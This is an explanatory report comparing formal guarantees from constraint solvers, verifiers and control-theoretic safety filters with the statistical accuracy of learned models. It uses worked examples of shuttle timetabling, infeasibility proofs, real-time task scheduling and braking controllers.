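# Formal guarantees and statistical accuracy: whether constraint-based decision systems offer safety that learned models cannot

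## What it means to satisfy a constraint by construction

A constraint-based decision system is a computer program that issues only decisions satisfying rules that people wrote in advance. Railways, airlines and factories use such programs to draw up timetables and rosters, and engineers build controllers for vehicles and machines on the same principle. A learned model, such as a neural network, is a decision rule that developers fit to data or improve by trial and error, and that they trust because it was right often enough in tests. The difference matters most where a bad decision can injure someone. Advocates of constraint-based systems argue that enforcing a rule on every decision gives a kind of safety that no test score can. Critics answer that the rules may be wrong, or that a rule that mattered may be missing.

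### Hard constraints, soft constraints and solvers

A small railway illustrates these terms. Three driverless shuttles, A, B and C, share a section of single track. A and B run east, C runs west, and each takes 10 minutes to cross. There are no signals, and the shuttles have no equipment to stop them before they hit an obstacle, so the timetable is the only protection. The operator sets two rules. Shuttles going the same way must start at least 3 minutes apart, and a shuttle going the opposite way must start at least 12 minutes after the previous one, which allows time for the crossing plus 2 minutes to spare.

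Both rules are hard constraints, which every issued decision must satisfy regardless of other goals. A timetable is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint in the model. Starting A at minute 0, B at minute 3 and C at minute 15 is feasible, since B follows A by 3 minutes and C follows B by 12.

Now suppose that C's passengers would like to leave by minute 10. The operator can write this as a soft constraint, a condition whose violation the program penalises but allows, and count each minute of lateness as one extra minute of waiting. The timetable above then has a total of 23 minutes, with 18 of waiting (0 + 3 + 15) and 5 of lateness. Sending C first, with the other two at 12 and 15, gives a total of 27, so the program lets C leave late. Starting C at minute 14 would lower the total to 21, but the gap behind B would shrink to 11 minutes, one less than required, and the program can't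 allow that however much it would lower the total.

The program that finds the timetable is a constraint solver, which searches for a decision that satisfies the stated constraints or shows that none exists. Constraint programming is one long-established way of building solvers. *Combining Constraint Programming and Machine Learning* (Cappart, Guns and colleagues, 2025) describes a constraint programming problem as a set of variables, the values each may take, and constraints that relate some of the variables to one another. Here the variables are the three start times. If each can be any whole minute from 0 to 15, there are 4,096 combinations, of which only four obey both rules.

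A solver avoids trying them all by alternating between choosing a value and propagation, which deletes the values that the choice has made impossible. If A starts at 0, B can no longer start before 3, nor C before 12. There must also be 12 minutes between B and C, which leaves only B at 3 and C at 15, so the choice of A's start settles the whole timetable. If some variable had run out of values, the solver would have gone back and tried another start for A.

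If the operator insists that all three shuttles start by minute 14, no timetable works, and the problem is infeasible. A sound solver never declares a decision feasible unless it satisfies the model's constraints. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that rejected every request would be sound. A complete solver, given enough time, finds a feasible decision if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. Such a proof requires more than a long search that finds nothing, and there are specific methods for producing one.

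"Complete" can also describe the rules themselves, in a different sense. A complete constraint set rules out every decision that would be unsafe in the world. Unlike the solver's completeness, which is a mathematical property of a program, the completeness of the rules depends on tracks, vehicles and people. The rules also seldom start out in a form that a program can use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned components, lists regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and experts' knowledge as the places where safety requirements are found. A phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only once somebody has specified the context and the assumptions, as somebody had to do on the shuttle line to turn it into the numbers 3 and 12.

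Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use the phrase "correctness by construction" for solvers that return a result only if it provably satisfies all the constraints. More generally, a guarantee by construction comes from how a system produces or checks its outputs, not from its test record. Cappart and colleagues qualify the guarantee of constraint programming, stating that any solution satisfies every requirement "in that model".

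### An average and a claim about each case

Suppose a larger operator, with many such sections, replaces the solver with a neural network trained on old timetables. In tests, 99.9% of the network's schedules are right, and this percentage is called its measured accuracy. The operator issues 10,000 schedules a day. If the test cases were representative, about 10 of them are bad each day, and the operator can't tell which ones from the accuracy figure.

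Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) criticizes statistical testing in general because a low error rate shows that critical errors are rare but not what form they will take. Suppose two networks for the shuttle line each score 99.9%, with ten schedules that break the rule. If the first network's ten schedules leave 11 minutes between opposing starts, they hurt nobody, since the crossing takes 10 minutes. If the second network's ten schedules leave only 5 minutes, shuttles would meet head-on.

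Better training data would not remove the difficulty. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) points out that even when the data faithfully represent the underlying population, a trained model performs well on average over cases drawn from that population, but not necessarily on a user's particular case.

The gap between the two kinds of claim is plainest in the definitions of Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Write $F(x)$ for a model's output on input $x$, $F^*(x)$ for the right answer, and $\mu$ for the distribution from which inputs come. The model is $\alpha$-correct if

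$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[F(x)=F^*(x)] \ge \alpha .$$

A model's accuracy is a probability over inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$ (and over any randomness in the model), so it describes the population of inputs and not any particular one. Soundness is a property of a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer after querying the system that proposed it. For every input $x$ and every wrong answer $y$, whatever system proposed it, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, a small number that a person has established by analysing the verifier. This definition does not depend on $\mu$, so the bound holds for unusual inputs as well as common ones.

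A verifier for the shuttle line is easy to write. It compares the differences between the three start times with 3 and 12, and its $s$ is zero. Placed between the network and the track, it would stop all of the day's 10 bad schedules. Kong and colleagues propose this arrangement for constraint problems in general. The system releases the network's answer if it passes the check and sends it back with a list of the violations if it fails. After a fixed number of attempts, the system hands the case to a sound and complete solver. Every answer therefore goes through a sound check before it reaches the user, so the share of released answers that violate a constraint is zero however poor the network is. A poor network makes the system slower, because more cases go to the solver.

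A learned model can therefore sit inside a system that has a guarantee by construction, so the contrast in this report is really between checked and unchecked outputs. (Researchers can also prove some properties of a trained network directly, without checking each output.) Kong and colleagues list three conditions for their arrangement: people can specify the hard constraints, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. The shuttles meet all three. A camera system that has to recognise pedestrians fails the first, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

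Measured accuracy also applies only to cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. If the network learned from weekday timetables with three shuttles and a festival brings seven, the 99.9% no longer applies. Kong and colleagues discuss a shift of this kind in Sudoku, where researchers trained networks on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in and tested them on puzzles with 17 to 34. Accuracy fell even though the rules stayed the same. A sound solver may take longer on the harder puzzles, but any grid it returns obeys the rules.

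### A wrong running time

The operator goes back to the solver, which again issues starts at 0, 3 and 15. The type of vehicle that runs as B has a speed limit that nobody has entered in the data. B takes 13 minutes to cross.

| Shuttle | Direction | Enters at | Leaves at, in the model | Leaves at, on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | east | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | east | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| C | west | 15 | 25 | meets B head-on |

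C enters at the eastern end at minute 15, while B, coming the other way, is still a minute from that end. With the true running time and the same 2-minute margin, C should have waited until minute 18.

The solver made no error. Its timetable satisfies both rules exactly, and a proof of this would be correct. The separate check would also have passed the timetable, because it compares the same start times with the same 12. Running more solvers would have produced the same agreement.

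The learned scheduler does not clearly avoid this problem. If its developers scored its outputs against the operator's two rules, they counted 0, 3 and 15 as correct, so the 99.9% includes the schedule that led to the collision. A network trained on recorded crossings might have learned that B is slower, which is an advantage of learning from data. But the operator could again know only how often the network allowed for B's pace, not whether it had learned to do so or would do so on the day.

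### Three links between a decision and safety

The word "guarantee" tends to obscure why the example fails. A guarantee protects people only if the output satisfies the constraints, the constraints rule out harm in the model, and the model matches the world.

Each can fail while the others hold. An unchecked network that starts C at minute 8 breaks the constraints. If an engineer types 9 where the opposing gap should be 12, the solver can issue start times of 0, 3 and 12. These satisfy every constraint it has, but C enters a minute before B leaves, even if each crossing takes the 10 minutes given in the model. A colleague could find that mistake at a desk by playing the timetable forward. The missing speed limit wouldn't show up that way, because the timetable is consistent with the model, so somebody has to time the crossings at the track.

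Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to achieve, has had a formula for this since the 1990s. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the framework behind it, and in Zave's own summary the environment is, where requirements are concerned, "the only thing". van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the formula as

$$\{\text{SPEC}, \text{ASM}, \text{DOM}\} \models \text{Req}.$$

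SPEC is the specification, the formal statement of what the system must and must not do. ASM holds the assumptions about the surroundings, DOM the properties that hold by natural law or physical constraint, and Req is what people want to be true in the world. The symbol $\models$ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the right-hand side is also true. For the shuttles, SPEC is the pair of rules about gaps, ASM includes the 10-minute crossing, and Req is that opposing shuttles are never on the section together. The entailment was valid, but one of the assumptions was false, so the entailment did not guarantee that the shuttles would be kept apart.

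Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake that must release when the driver wants to start. Software cannot detect what the driver wants, so the engineers specify that the brake releases when the motor speeds up. This assumes that the motor speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator, and that people press it only when they want to start. But on a hot day, the air conditioning can come on and raise the motor speed by itself. The controller then meets its specification by releasing the brake, although nobody meant the car to move. Van Lamsweerde warns that correct derivations from unrealistic assumptions can lead to fatal errors.

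People have long disagreed about how far proof can reach along this chain. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith addressed the question in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. As Ladkin reports it, Smith argued that designers first form a model of their problem and then write a program in terms of that model, and that mathematical verification is no help in judging how the model relates to the world. Smith concluded that people could not sleep more easily even if all the new systems of the day were proven correct. Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic, and it does go too far for the shuttles, because a proof that every timetable respects the 12-minute gap rules out one cause of death and lets the operator put the remaining effort into checking the stopwatch measurements.

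The narrower claim has lasted better. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns software agents that spend money under enforced limits, repeats it with an everyday example. A proof that the recorded payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates defects in the stated requirement from defects in the model of the world, and argues that nobody can certify that the model has no defects. Tests cannot do it, because the world is open and some conditions arise only after testing ends. A formal description of the world cannot do it either, because it is another model. This rules out proof that the model is correct, but people can still gather evidence, for example by timing B every morning.

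Learned models depend on the world in the same way, but the dependence is harder to see. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) observes that behaviour learned from data implicitly relies on assumptions about the training distribution and the operating environment. The solver's assumption about running times is written as a 10 in a table, so an engineer who learns of the speed limit can find and change it. In a learned model, the corresponding assumption is spread across the training examples. Written constraints are therefore easier to correct, an advantage separate from any proof, but this helps only if someone learns of the speed limit and checks the table.

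Kong and colleagues answer the objection that real constraints are often only partly known by arguing that enforcing the known ones is strictly better than enforcing none. They are right about the listed constraints. A shuttle operator is better off with the 12-minute rule enforced than without it, provided that enforcement does not lead the operator to stop timing the shuttles.

Constraint-based systems guarantee that each output satisfies the stated constraints. An accuracy figure, however high, is an average over cases, so it can't guarantee this for each output. How much safety the guarantee adds depends on how often harm comes from decisions that break a stated constraint, rather than from compliant decisions made when a constraint, number or physical assumption was missing or wrong.

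## Proofs about schedules

The shuttle problem is infeasible if every shuttle must start between minute 0 and minute 14. A person can prove this by checking each possible position in the order for C, the only westbound shuttle. If C goes last, A and B start at minutes 0 and 3 at the earliest, so C can't start before 15. If C goes first, at minute 0, the eastbound shuttles can start at 12 and 15 at the earliest. If C goes between the other two, it starts at 12 or later, and the last shuttle at 24 or later. Every order therefore needs a start after minute 14. Raising the limit to 15 makes a timetable possible with C first or last.

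### Pruning, branching and backtracking

A solver reaches the same conclusion by a general method that *Constraint Programming for Scheduling* (Van Hentenryck, 2022) calls "branch and prune". Each variable has a domain, the set of values it may still take. Each start time has the domain 0 to 14, which makes 3,375 combinations.

Pruning is also called propagation, and each constraint has its own small algorithm for it, called a propagator. For example, A and C must start at least 12 minutes apart. If A started at minute 5, C would have to start at minute 17 or later, or at −7 or earlier. C's domain contains no such value, so the propagator deletes 5 from A's domain. By the same reasoning, the propagators delete every value from 3 to 11 from the domains of all three shuttles. A deletion in one domain can make further deletions possible elsewhere, so the solver reruns the affected propagators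 until nothing changes. Cappart and colleagues note that this process must stop, because finite domains have only so many values to delete.

Six values now remain in each domain, and propagation cannot remove any more because each value still satisfies each rule with some partner value. The solver therefore branches, splitting the problem into cases and pruning each one separately. Suppose it separates late starts for C from early ones.

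| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original domains | 0–14 | 0–14 | 0–14 |
| After propagation | 0–2, 12–14 | 0–2, 12–14 | 0–2, 12–14 |
| C late: 12-minute rule | 0–2 | 0–2 | 12–14 |
| C late: 3-minute rule | none | none | 12–14 |
| C early: 12-minute rule | 12–14 | 12–14 | 0–2 |
| C early: 3-minute rule | none | none | 0–2 |

When C is late, the 12-minute rule confines A and B to minutes 0 to 2, where they can't start 3 minutes apart, so their domains become empty. The solver then backtracks by restoring the domains it had before the split and trying the case in which C is early, which fails in the same way. The order with C in the middle needs no separate case because the 12-minute rule doesn't allow one shuttle before C and another after it.

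When every case has run out of values, the solver has proved that no feasible schedule exists. A propagator deletes only values that can't be part of any feasible schedule in the current case, and the cases at each split together cover everything that remains. If a feasible schedule existed, its three start times would survive every deletion and fall into one of the cases at each split, so that case could never run out of values. A search that skips unpromising cases can't prove infeasibility this way, however long it runs.

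A returned schedule needs less support. When the limit is 15 and the solver reaches 0, 3 and 15, every domain holds one value, and each propagator tests whether those values satisfy its constraint. If all the tests pass, the schedule is feasible, whatever happened earlier in the search. A faulty propagator that deleted too many values could make the solver miss feasible schedules or wrongly declare that none exist, but it would not make an infeasible schedule pass a correct final test.

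How much branching a solver needs depends on how much its propagators can deduce. In an example of Van Hentenryck's, four variables must take different values from 1 to 4 and add up to at most 9. There is no solution, because four different values from that range always add up to 10. But one propagator checks only that the values differ and another checks only the sum, so the solver has to branch before it finds a contradiction. In a large problem, it can run into essentially the same contradiction thousands of times.

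Modern solvers avoid much of this repetition by recording the cause of each failure as a new constraint. In the example, the solver deduces that if the second variable is 2, the third and fourth can't both be 2 or more. They would have to be 3 and 4, and the first variable is at least 1, so the total would be at least 10. On one problem of colouring a graph with four colours, Van Hentenryck reports 462,672 failures without this technique and 18 with it. Researchers call the technique learning, but Cappart and colleagues distinguish it from machine learning because it is deductive. Each recorded constraint follows from the original ones, so it can't exclude a feasible schedule.

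### Why infeasibility takes a longer certificate

Anyone can check the timetable 0, 3, 15 with three subtractions. For 100 shuttles there would be 4,950 pairs to compare, which is still trivial for a computer, but the number of possible running orders has 158 digits. Solvers rule out most of these orders without checking each one, but no known method does this quickly in every case. Van Hentenryck points out that the problem is NP-hard even for a single machine that processes one task at a time, where each task has a duration, an earliest start and a due date.

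A certificate is evidence, supplied with an answer, that a simple independent program can check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in NP.

For the question "is there a feasible timetable?", the timetable itself is the certificate. A "no" has no comparable object to show, and the evidence has to account for all 3,375 combinations. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, define a proof of infeasibility as a sequence of steps. Each step derives new constraints from the original ones or from those that earlier steps derived, and the last step derives "false". If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the start times of the shuttles,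 six steps are enough for the limit of 14:

1. $c \le 2$ or $c \ge 12$, from the 12-minute rule and the limits.
2. If $c \ge 12$, then $a \le 2$ and $b \le 2$, from the 12-minute rule and the limits.
3. $c \ge 12$ is impossible, from step 2 and the 3-minute rule.
4. If $c \le 2$, then $a \ge 12$ and $b \ge 12$, from the 12-minute rule and the limits.
5. $c \le 2$ is impossible, from step 4 and the 3-minute rule.
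6. False, from steps 1, 3 and 5.

To check a proof that a problem is infeasible, a checker confirms that each line follows from its stated reasons, which requires no search. Some solvers write such proofs as they run, which is useful because solvers have bugs. But the proofs can be long, since one taken from a long search can have a step for every failed branch. Most complexity theorists believe that some infeasible problems have no short proof in any format, because otherwise NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate.

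### Running out of time

A complete solver settles every problem "given enough time", but it may not finish before the morning's first departure. Van Hentenryck reports running times for a program that schedules the loading and unloading of ships at a container port. In one group of tests, the average rose from 0.05 seconds for 5 shipments to almost 30 minutes for 25. That program was looking for the best schedule, which is harder than finding a feasible one. Operators therefore set a time limit, so a solver may stop with neither a schedule nor a proof that none exists.

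Krupke's *Parameters*, a chapter of a guide to the constraint solver CP-SAT, lists the solver's result codes. FEASIBLE and OPTIMAL come with a solution. INFEASIBLE means that no solution can satisfy all the constraints. UNKNOWN means that the solver neither found a solution nor proved that none exists. By contrast, Hexaly's *Infeasibility and Inconsistency*, a documentation page for a commercial optimizer, defines INFEASIBLE to mean only that the search found no feasible solution, though a longer search might have found one. Hexaly reports INCONSISTENT when it has proved that no solution exists.

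An engineer who moves from CP-SAT to Hexaly and interprets the results the same way would mistake a time-out for proof that no timetable exists. Somebody would then probably relax a safety rule to get a timetable, when another ten minutes of search would have found one under the original rule. A time-out doesn't show whether a timetable exists, so the operator should treat it as a refusal and either hold the shuttles or run a timetable that has already passed the check.

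### Schedulers that return a broken rule

Many schedulers that describe problems in terms of constraints use local search instead of this exhaustive search. Local search starts from a complete schedule, however bad, and repeatedly changes one or a few assignments to improve a score. Timefold's *Constraints*, from the documentation of one such program, gives "0hard/-257medium/-6119520soft" as a sample score, where the zero means that the plan breaks no hard constraint. The program compares hard scores first, so a plan that breaks a million soft constraints ranks above one that breaks a single hard constraint, as Timefold's *Constraints and score* explains.

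This ranking protects the hard constraints only if the program finds a feasible plan. By default Timefold gives every variable a value, and if no feasible solution exists, the "best solution" it returns is infeasible. Suppose the shuttle operator used such a program with the limit of 14 and a penalty of one hard point for each missing minute. Starts at 0, 3 and 14 would score −1, because C starts 11 minutes after B, one minute too soon. No timetable scores better, so the program could return this one as its best. A complete solver would return no timetable, only a proof that none is feasible.

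Local search can also miss a feasible timetable. With the limit at 15, consider starts at 0, 2 and 14, where B is a minute too close behind A. Moving B to 3 puts it only 11 minutes before C, which is too close. Moving C to 15 leaves A and B as close as they were, and no new start for A helps. A search that changes one start at a time and accepts only improvements stops there, although the feasible timetable 0, 3 and 15 is two changes away. Practical programs also accept some changes that don't improve the score, which usually gets them past such points but isn't guaranteed to. Apache KIE, the project behind a similar scheduler called OptaPlanner, states only that the best solution found is "likely to be feasible".

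Developers give two reasons for this design. Red Hat's *Score calculation performance tricks* says that many optimization algorithms rely on the freedom to break hard constraints, so forbidding violations during the search can do long-term harm. Timefold says that the least infeasible plan helps a business estimate which resources it lacks. These are good reasons to let the program produce an infeasible plan, but not to carry that plan out.

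The guarantee therefore comes from the final check, not from the system being "constraint-based". A local-search scheduler that releases a plan only when its hard score is zero offers the same assurance about released plans as a complete solver, provided that the score is correct. Timefold recommends testing the score calculation against an independent implementation, since a constraint might consistently match the wrong pattern. Unlike a complete solver, local search can't prove that no feasible plan exists. According to Krupke, CP-SAT combines the two approaches, running incomplete search methods alongside complete ones as soon as it has two parallel workers.

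Some developers drop even the ranking and combine everything into one score, with a large weight on safety rules. Timefold describes this practice as broken. If each missing minute of separation adds a penalty of 1,000 points and each minute of waiting adds 1, the program will give up a minute of separation to save 1,001 minutes of waiting, so the separation rule is a soft constraint, whatever it is called in the code.

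### Deadlines inside a computer

Real-time computing, which deals with programs that must finish by a deadline, has its own proofs about schedules. For example, a processor on a shuttle might run three tasks. A speed task reads the speed sensor, a motor task adjusts the motor and a door task checks the door locks. The table gives the longest time each task can run and its period, the shortest interval between two of its starts. Each task must finish within its period.

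| Task | Priority | Run time (ms) | Period and deadline (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | high | 1 | 4 |
| Motor | middle | 2 | 6 |
| Door | low | 3 | 12 |

The processor always runs the waiting task with the highest priority and interrupts any other. The door task is the one at risk, since both of the others can delay it. Its response time is the longest that can pass between the moment it becomes ready and the moment it finishes. Baruah, Ekberg and Sudvarg (2025), in *Learning-assisted schedulability analysis*, set out the standard condition, whose smallest solution satisfies

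$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j .$$

$R_i$ is the response time of task $i$, $C_i$ is its run time, and $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority, which have run times $C_j$ and periods $T_j$. The brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ round up, so $\lceil R_i/T_j \rceil$ is the largest number of times that task $j$ can become ready while task $i$ is waiting or running. The unknown $R_i$ appears on both sides because a longer wait allows more interruptions. An engineer solves the equation by starting with the task's own run time and feeding each result back in.

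For the door task, the calculation starts with its own running time of 3 ms. In 3 ms the other tasks can each run once, which gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. In 6 ms the speed task can run twice, which gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. In 7 ms the motor task can also run twice, which gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. In 9 ms the speed task can run three times, which gives 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. Repeating the step with 10 ms gives 10 again, so the response time is 10 ms, within the door task's 12 ms deadline. The same method gives 1 ms for the speed task and 3 ms for the motor task.

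This result covers every pattern in which the tasks can become ready, as long as each task keeps to its run time and period. There are infinitely many such patterns, so testing could not cover them all. The three response times also serve as a certificate, because a checker only has to substitute each one into the condition once and compare it with the deadline.

Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the processor always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. Failure is then easier to certify than safety, the reverse of the shuttle example. An engineer can show that such a system can fail by finding one interval in which the tasks require more processor time than the interval contains, but showing that it never fails requires ruling out every such interval, and the number to check can grow exponentially. Baruah and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether the system is safe is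 coNP-complete when deadlines can be shorter than periods, so a short certificate of safety is unlikely to exist in general. An engineer who wants checkable evidence of safety may therefore have a reason to prefer fixed priorities, even where earliest-deadline-first scheduling uses the processor more efficiently.

The proof depends on the run times it is given. If the speed task sometimes takes 2 ms, perhaps because the sensor has to repeat a reading, the calculation for the door task goes from 3 to 7, 11 and then 13 ms, which is past the deadline. In the worst case, the speed task uses 6 of the first 12 ms and the motor task uses 4, so the door task gets only 2 of the 3 it needs. The original proof was valid, but only for a speed task that never takes more than 1 ms. If the engineers got that figure by timing the task a thousand times and taking the longest run, the proof depends on a sample,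 and its conclusion is no more certain than the claim that no later run will take longer.

### Choosing which rule to give up

A proof about a timetable depends in the same way on the durations, resources and rules that people enter. Krupke warns that a solver's bounds on the quality of a solution can be falsely reassuring, since neither the model nor the data are typically perfect. Timefold tells its customers not to presume that a business knows all its constraints in advance, and to expect changes after the first releases. A constraint missed until after release costs a delivery company money and annoys some drivers, but on the shuttle line it might lead to a collision.

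When a problem is infeasible, somebody has to drop or loosen a constraint, or else stop the service. Solvers can help locate the conflict. Bleukx and colleagues describe the minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that can't all hold together but would be satisfiable if any one of them were removed. Hexaly gives an example with three constraints. One requires $3x + y \ge 20$, where $x$ is 0 or 1, and another requires $y^3 \le 250$, so $y$ is at most 6 and the sum at most 9. These two conflict regardless of the third, and the program reports only them. Bleukx and colleagues caution that in large problems even a minimal subset can be too big for a person to understand easily.

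On the shuttle line, the conflict involves both gap rules and the limit of 14. Letting the last shuttle start at 15 resolves it. So does cutting the opposing gap from 12 minutes to 11, or the following gap from 3 to 2. The solver would certify any of the resulting timetables. But the later start makes somebody wait an extra minute, while the shorter opposing gap removes half of the spare time that keeps C from meeting B. The proof of infeasibility doesn't distinguish between these changes, so the operator needs to know why each number is there.

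Stopping the service is the safe choice for shuttles standing in a station. It is less clearly safe for a hospital when no night roster satisfies its rest rules, because patients still need care overnight.

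## Proofs about control systems

A moving shuttle cannot safely do nothing while its computer searches for a better plan. Its controller, the program that sets its speed and brakes, must choose an action several times a second, and each choice limits later ones. A scheduler can check a complete timetable before anything moves, but a controller picks one action at a time, so an action can satisfy every rule now and still leave no safe action later.

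Suppose the operator fits the shuttles with obstacle sensors, and a shuttle travelling at 20 m/s detects a fallen tree 45 metres ahead. The shuttle can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every half-second. The only hard constraint is that the shuttle must not hit the tree. Holding the speed for another half-second satisfies this constraint, because the shuttle covers 10 metres and 35 remain. But stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, so the collision is now unavoidable, even though the shuttle hasn't violated the constraint yet.

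### An invariant for braking

The controller needs a stricter condition than "no collision yet", and it has to be one that the controller can always preserve. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the shuttle, a suitable invariant is that the gap $d$ to the tree is at least the stopping distance. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, this means

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} .$$

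The controller can preserve the invariant with a simple rule. It holds the speed only if the gap is at least $v\,t + v^2/(2b)$, where $t$ is the reaction time, here the half-second until the next decision. Otherwise it brakes fully. (A version that lets the shuttle accelerate needs a larger gap.)

The proof is by induction: it shows that the invariant holds at the start and that no step can break it. The shuttle starts with enough room to stop. The controller holds the speed only if the gap is at least $v\,t + v^2/(2b)$, so after the shuttle travels $v\,t$, at least the stopping distance is left. If the controller brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The controller has no other options, so the invariant holds after any number of steps, and the shuttle never hits the tree. This proof covers every combination of speed and starting gap that satisfies the invariant,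 whereas a test run covers only one.

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the rule requires 10 + 40 = 50 metres. On a slippery road with a braking rate of 2.5 m/s², the shuttle needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres. A controller that engineers proved safe at 50 metres then leaves the shuttle 40 metres too little room to stop, and it hits the tree at about 14 m/s. The cause is a wrong number, as it was when nobody had entered shuttle B's speed limit. But shuttle B's running time was wrong every day, so timing a trip would have revealed the error, while a braking rate that was correct in the morning can be wrong after an hour of rain.

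### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function turns an invariant into a number that a program can track. The function $h$ gives a value to each state of the system, which for the shuttle is its gap and speed. The value is zero or more on the safe states and negative on all others. "Safe" here excludes states in which a collision hasn't happened yet but can no longer be avoided. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, the controller must choose an action for which

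$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, because each new value must be at least $1-\gamma$ times the previous one, and $1-\gamma$ is at least zero. After $k$ steps, $h(x_k)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$, so $h$ can shrink towards zero.

For the shuttle, $h$ can be $d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance to spare after a full stop. With a gap of 70 metres at 20 m/s, $h$ is 30 metres. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, $h$ must still be at least 22.5 metres after the next half-second. Suppose a neural network controls the shuttle and proposes to hold the speed. The gap would fall to 60 metres and $h$ to 20, which is too low. A safety filter is a component that replaces any proposed action that would break a stated constraint. Here it detects the violation before the command reaches the motor and substitutes the smallest correction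 that meets the condition, braking at about 1.2 m/s².

The filter needs the proposed action and a model that predicts the next state, but no information about how the network chose that action. The guarantee is therefore the same for a good network and a bad one, though a bad one makes the ride jerky. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter would let the shuttle hold its speed until the gap shrank to 50 metres and then brake hard. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the shuttle slow down earlier and more gently.

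Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part, because somebody has to prove that every safe state allows at least one action that meets the condition. The gap alone fails this requirement, although it stays positive as long as there is no collision. With 5 metres left at 20 m/s, no amount of braking can keep the gap from going negative, so the filter would have no acceptable action to substitute. Full braking always meets the condition if $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, because it leaves $h$ unchanged.

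For more complicated machines, the search for such a function may fail. Samari, Abate and colleagues stress in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) that engineers can conclude nothing about safety from a failed search. They also observe that the classical methods assume an accurate model, which engineers often lack. Engineers can estimate a model from data, but it is hard to quantify how far it differs from the real machine. When the disturbances are random, the guarantee is usually a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

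### Keeping a safe action available

Reachability analysis deals with uncertainty by calculating every state the system could reach. Suppose the shuttle's true speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, its brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², and its sensor's reading of the gap can be off by a metre. In the worst case, the shuttle needs 10.5 + 55.1 = 65.6 metres to stop, so it must start braking when the sensor shows 66.6 metres. Each uncertainty increases the required distance, and together they add almost 17 metres to the original 50.

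When motion is more complicated, programs can rarely calculate the exact set of reachable states, so they calculate a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, neither does the exact one. If it does include one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution in its general definition of a guaranteed safe system. It requires the model of the world to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and to overestimate those effects where feasible.

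Model predictive control applies constraint solving to a moving machine. At each step a solver plans the next few seconds, the machine carries out only the first action, and the solver plans again. A feasible plan at one step can lead to a state with no feasible plan at the next. If the tree is 25 metres away, a solver that plans one second ahead could hold the shuttle at 20 m/s, since the shuttle would cover only 20 metres in that second. Half a second later, the tree is 15 metres away. Even under full braking the shuttle would cover 17.5 metres in the next second, so no plan is feasible.

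Recursive feasibility means that if a plan satisfying the constraints exists at one step, one will also exist at the next. Engineers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a state that the machine can safely stay in, such as a standstill. At the next step, completing the old plan and staying in that state a little longer is then a feasible plan. The machine can also carry on with the old plan if the solver runs out of time.

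Reinforcement learning improves a decision rule by trial and error, and the trials can be dangerous. A shield restricts the learner to actions that a program has already found safe. To build one, engineers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and list, for each cell and action, every cell that might come next. The program deletes any action that could lead to an unsafe cell. If a cell has no actions left, the program counts it as unsafe too, and it repeats the process until nothing changes. The learner then chooses freely among the remaining actions, both during and after training. Many other methods known as safe reinforcement learning only penalise safety violations or limit their average number, so researchers have to measure how many still occur. Shields can become impractical when many quantities describe the state, because the number of cells typically grows exponentially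 with the number of quantities.

Engineers can also use the Simplex architecture, which leaves a complex controller in charge as long as a simple backup could still take over safely. For the shuttle, the backup is full braking, and a monitor switches to it when the gap falls below the required 50 metres. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the monitor, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft works on the same principle, with the pilot as the main controller.

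The methods differ in what they assume.

| Method | Motion of the machine | Disturbances | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function and filter | A model predicts the next state for every action | None in the basic version, otherwise within a stated limit | The state is exact, or the error has a known limit |
| Reachability analysis | The true motion lies within the modelled range | Anything within a stated range | The true state is in the starting set |
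| Predictive control | The machine follows the plan | None in the basic version; robust versions leave a margin | The plan starts from the true state |
| Shield | The model lists every possible next cell | The list covers them, without needing their probabilities | The program identifies the right cell |
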